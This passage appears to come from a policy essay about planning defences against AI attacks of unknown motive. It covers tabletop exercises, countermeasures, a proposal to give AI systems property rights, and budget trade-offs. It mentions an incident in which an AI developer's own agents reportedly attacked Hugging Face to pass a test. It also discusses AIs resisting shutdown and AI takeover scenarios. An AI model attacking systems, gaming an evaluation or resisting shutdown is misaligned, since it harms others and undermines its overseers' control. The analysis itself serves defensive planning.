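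The exercises tested the value of knowing the attacker's identity more directly than the value of knowing its motive. The players compared several suspects in the opening turn, but in the next turn they all faced an AI with unexplained goals. No group faced the same AI with a different motive, so the results can't show how much the motive would have changed their advice, though the players thought it mattered. They had to guess what the AI wanted, and said they would need to understand its motives and psychology better to communicate with it. They also wanted a way to tell whether an AI's attack was deliberate or accidental.

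Knowing a human attacker's identity often reveals a good deal about their motive. American officials who learned that China was responsible for an attack could draw on decades of experience with its government, but if they learned that an unfamiliar AI was responsible, they would still know very little about its aims. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI knew which systems to shut down because it knew that the attackers were its own agents. Knowing that the agents were worried about the scorer would have suggested another remedy, reassuring them.

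Four runs can't establish how a real government would behave, especially since most of the players were analysts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND and its partners have since used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. A future exercise could test the effect of motive directly by giving different groups the same attack with different explanations for it.

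### Sorting the countermeasures

Some protections against an AI attack work against almost any attacker, while others work only if the danger has a particular source. The table sorts the main protections by the assumptions they require about the motive.

| Measure | What it helps against | What it assumes about the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Secured infrastructure and backup systems | Attacks on infrastructure, and many accidents | Very little |
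| Disease surveillance | Any outbreak, deliberate or natural | Very little |
| Alignment training | AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend | The AI's own goals are the problem |
| Screening users | People who want to misuse an AI | A human supplies the objective |
| Bargaining with an AI | An AI that wants something people can provide | The AI's goals leave room for a deal |

Disease surveillance is one measure whose value doesn't depend on the AI's motive. Vermeer's extinction study recommended it, and so did Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) in another RAND report, *Infinite Potential*, after exercises about AI and biology. It would be useful even if no AI ever attacked anyone, because people will keep catching new diseases. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a similar case for resilience in general. He argues that a country's net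 gain from AI depends on the costs of accidents, misuse and wider disruption, so limiting those costs is part of competing successfully.

These measures mainly make an attempt less likely to succeed, although strong defences can also discourage a cautious attacker from trying. The other three mainly make an attempt less likely to happen, so they depend on an account of what causes attempts.

A measure's usefulness may depend on the AI's objective even if it doesn't depend on the motive. Disease surveillance would not help stop an AI from gaining control through political influence. Backup power stations might even help an AI that had taken over and needed electricity.

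*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, divides the reasons an AI might do harm into misuse and misalignment. This division helps show what user screening can achieve. Screening might keep a terrorist away from a powerful model, but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because no user told the agents that attacked it to do so.

Alignment training can fail in the opposite way, because an obedient AI also obeys a murderer. An AI trained to refuse murderous orders would be safer against both kinds of threat. Salib and Goldstein also point out that two hostile groups could each align an AI with their own interests, and the AIs would then be in conflict too. Much therefore depends on whose goals developers try to give the AI.

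### Making a deal with an AI

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. This is meant to protect people by giving the systems something to lose. Companies already have these rights, and the proposal doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that built it. If only 40 per cent of its goals overlap with the company's, the company would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, which gives people a stronger reason to disable it quickly. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither attacked. The payoffs below are invented, with the people's payoff first and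 the AI's second.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI does not attack, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither attacked.

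Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't change much, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising never to switch it off wouldn't work well either, because people couldn't guarantee they would keep the promise as AI systems became more capable. Neither side could enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach couldn't go to court afterwards.

Salib and Goldstein propose many small bargains instead. For example, people might offer an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would gain from each bargain, and an attack would end all future trade. Suppose the prospect of trade raises the payoff from mutual peace to 8 each. Keeping the peace with a peaceful opponent is then twice as good as attacking it. But fighting back is still the best response to an attack, so with these numbers each side would need some confidence that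 the other won't attack.

Giving an AI the right to own property could work if it wants resources and cares about the future. It wouldn't work if the AI wanted people dead as an end in itself, or if it was carrying out a terrorist's orders and had no use for property. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test, and owning property wouldn't have helped them do that. People would also need to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think they might for a long time, even if AI systems became better at every job, because an AI's time could become too valuable to spend on minor tasks.

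If the assumption about motive is wrong, giving AI systems these rights could do harm. An AI that was planning an attack could use its contracts to rent computers and hire people. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs are less likely to use their rights to gain power than it seems. They may be right, but a government can protect its power grid without settling that question. If nobody attacks the grid, the worst outcome is usually that the government has wasted some money.

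### Planning without a named enemy

The American armed forces have also tried planning without specifying an enemy. For decades they had prepared mainly to fight the Soviet Union. In 1991, with the Soviet threat receding, General Colin Powell told Congress that he was "running out of demons" and had only the leaders of North Korea and Cuba left (Conetta and Knight, *Dueling with Uncertainty*, 1998). Planners in the late 1990s relied on two main scenarios, a North Korean invasion of the South and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Some analysts, including Paul Davis at RAND, thought these were too narrow.

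The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) announced a change from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning, which would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it would be or where the war would occur. The department argued that nobody could know which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate the methods an enemy might use. Analysts who study an AI attack without specifying a motive reason in much the same way.

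In USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), Colonel Michael Pietrucha objects that planners can't judge how useful a weapon is without knowing whom they will fight. A short-range stealth fighter might be very useful in Europe, which has plenty of airfields. In a war with China, the distances would be much greater and Okinawa would be the only viable base for such aircraft, so a long-range bomber would probably be more useful. An imaginary enemy has no location, so planners can justify almost any advanced weapon by imagining conditions in which it would help.

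Pietrucha's argument also suggests that this kind of planning has no natural spending limit. The foreword to the 2001 review, completed just after the September 11th attacks, says that the nation "can afford to spend what is needed" to deter future adversaries, but what is needed depends on which adversaries its planners imagine. Davis's version of the approach did require planners to work within economic limits, but planners can't work out what to buy from a limit on the total budget alone.

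Pietrucha's favourite alternative is AirLand Battle, a doctrine the US Army introduced in 1981 for fighting the Soviet Union in central Europe. He praises it for focusing on a particular enemy in a particular place. But the force it produced fought Iraq in the desert in 1991, and he counts that as a success, so preparing for one enemy evidently helped the army fight a different one.

*Bad Idea*, a 2017 reply from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, argues that the dispute is largely false, because capabilities-based planners also assess threats but consider a wider range of them. Neither of the two scenarios from the 1990s came true in the following years. The United States invaded Iraq, and North Korea did not invade the South. In CSIS's view, the harder problem is how to divide money between known weaknesses and threats that might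 appear later.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* describes how a later defence secretary, Robert Gates, moved Pentagon planning back towards specific, current dangers.

CSIS's advice to consider many threats suits AI better than preparing for only one enemy. Analysts could test each defence against an AI that wants human extinction, an AI that wants control, an AI that wants more computing power, and a terrorist who uses AI. A defence that helped in most of these cases would be a good candidate for funding. But a defence against three very unlikely attackers may be less useful than a defence against one likely attacker, so analysts would still need some idea of how likely each attacker is.

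### Preparing for the worst case

Planners sometimes try to avoid estimating probabilities by preparing for the worst case. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, criticised this in his 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking*. He argued that people who reason this way consider what could go wrong but neglect the rest of the decision, including the downsides of the precautions. They also expect anyone who disagrees to prove that the disaster is impossible. People can use the same reasoning to defend opposite policies, because they can usually imagine one disaster that follows from acting and another from not acting.

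The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made a related objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid an activity until they know it is safe. Precautions create risks too, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both the activity and the precaution. Stopping AI development might delay new medicines, and a government that could switch off every robot might abuse that power.

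When the possible harm is enormous, tiny differences in probability can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a 10-billion-dollar programme would reduce an AI attack's chance of killing everyone from 40 to 20 per cent. If the chance of an attack is one in a million, the programme saves 1,600 lives in expectation, at about 6 million dollars each. American regulators often accept higher costs per life saved. If the chance is one in a billion, the programme saves fewer than two lives in expectation, at about 6 billion dollars each. Nobody has evidence about AI motives that could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. A planner who ignores the probability could justify the same spending in either case.

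Defenders of precaution reply that existential catastrophes are a special case because they are irreversible. Governments often improve their defences after an attack, but they couldn't do so after extinction or a permanent takeover. Sunstein accepts part of this argument. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he says it can be sensible to pay to keep options open when people face irreversible harm and expect to learn more, much as an investor might pay for the right to buy something later.

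This is a good argument for preparing now if it would be too late to prepare during an attack. The argument holds even if an attack isn't certain, though how much preparation is worthwhile still depends on how likely an attack is. Precautions can also be hard to reverse. If a government gave AI systems property rights and they became rich and influential, the government might struggle to take those rights away.

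### Dividing a budget

Suppose a government has 10 billion dollars, enough for only one of two programmes. A containment programme would make it harder for a rogue AI to spread between data centres. It would cut the chance that an attempted AI attack causes an existential catastrophe from 40 to 20 per cent, but would have no other benefit. A disease surveillance programme would cut that chance only from 40 to 36 per cent, but would also remove 0.2 percentage points of existential risk from pandemics unrelated to AI. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the small chance that both kinds of catastrophe happen.

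If p is the chance of an attempt, the two programmes reduce the total risk by:

Containment: 0.20 × p

Surveillance: 0.002 + 0.04 × p

| Chance of an attempt | Risk removed by containment | Risk removed by surveillance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 percentage points | 0.204 percentage points | Surveillance |
| 1% | 0.2 percentage points | 0.24 percentage points | Surveillance |
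| 1.25% | 0.25 percentage points | 0.25 percentage points | Equal |
| 10% | 2 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points | Containment |

Both programmes would work without anyone knowing an AI's motive, but the government can't choose between them without some view of how likely an attempt is. It only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 1.25 per cent, so people who put it at 5 per cent and 30 per cent can agree to fund containment. Someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent will disagree with both, and more research on data centres or pandemics might not resolve the disagreement.

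The irreversibility of the harm also doesn't help the government choose between the two programmes, because both prevent existential catastrophes. It is a reason to increase the total budget, perhaps by enough to pay for both.

The source of the motive matters if the government could spend the containment money on alignment training instead. Suppose the training would prevent three-quarters of the attempts that come from an AI's own goals and none of those that people order. Suppose also that the chance of an attempt is 10 per cent, that both kinds succeed 40 per cent of the time, and that containment would reduce the risk of a successful attack by 2 percentage points. If nine in ten attempts come from an AI's own goals, alignment training reduces the risk by 2.7 points, which is better than containment. If only three in ten do, it reduces the risk by 0.9 points, and containment is better.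 With these figures, alignment training is better only if more than two-thirds of attempts come from an AI's own goals.

Before choosing between the original two programmes, the government might consider paying for research on AI motives. Suppose it thinks the chance of an attempt is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent. If it has to choose now, it should pick containment, which removes about 1.01 percentage points of risk on average. If research could first reveal the true figure, the government could choose the better programme in each case and remove about 1.10 percentage points on average. The improvement is small because containment is already the right choice in the case where most of the risk lies. Research on motives would therefore have some value to this government, but not enough to justify a long delay.
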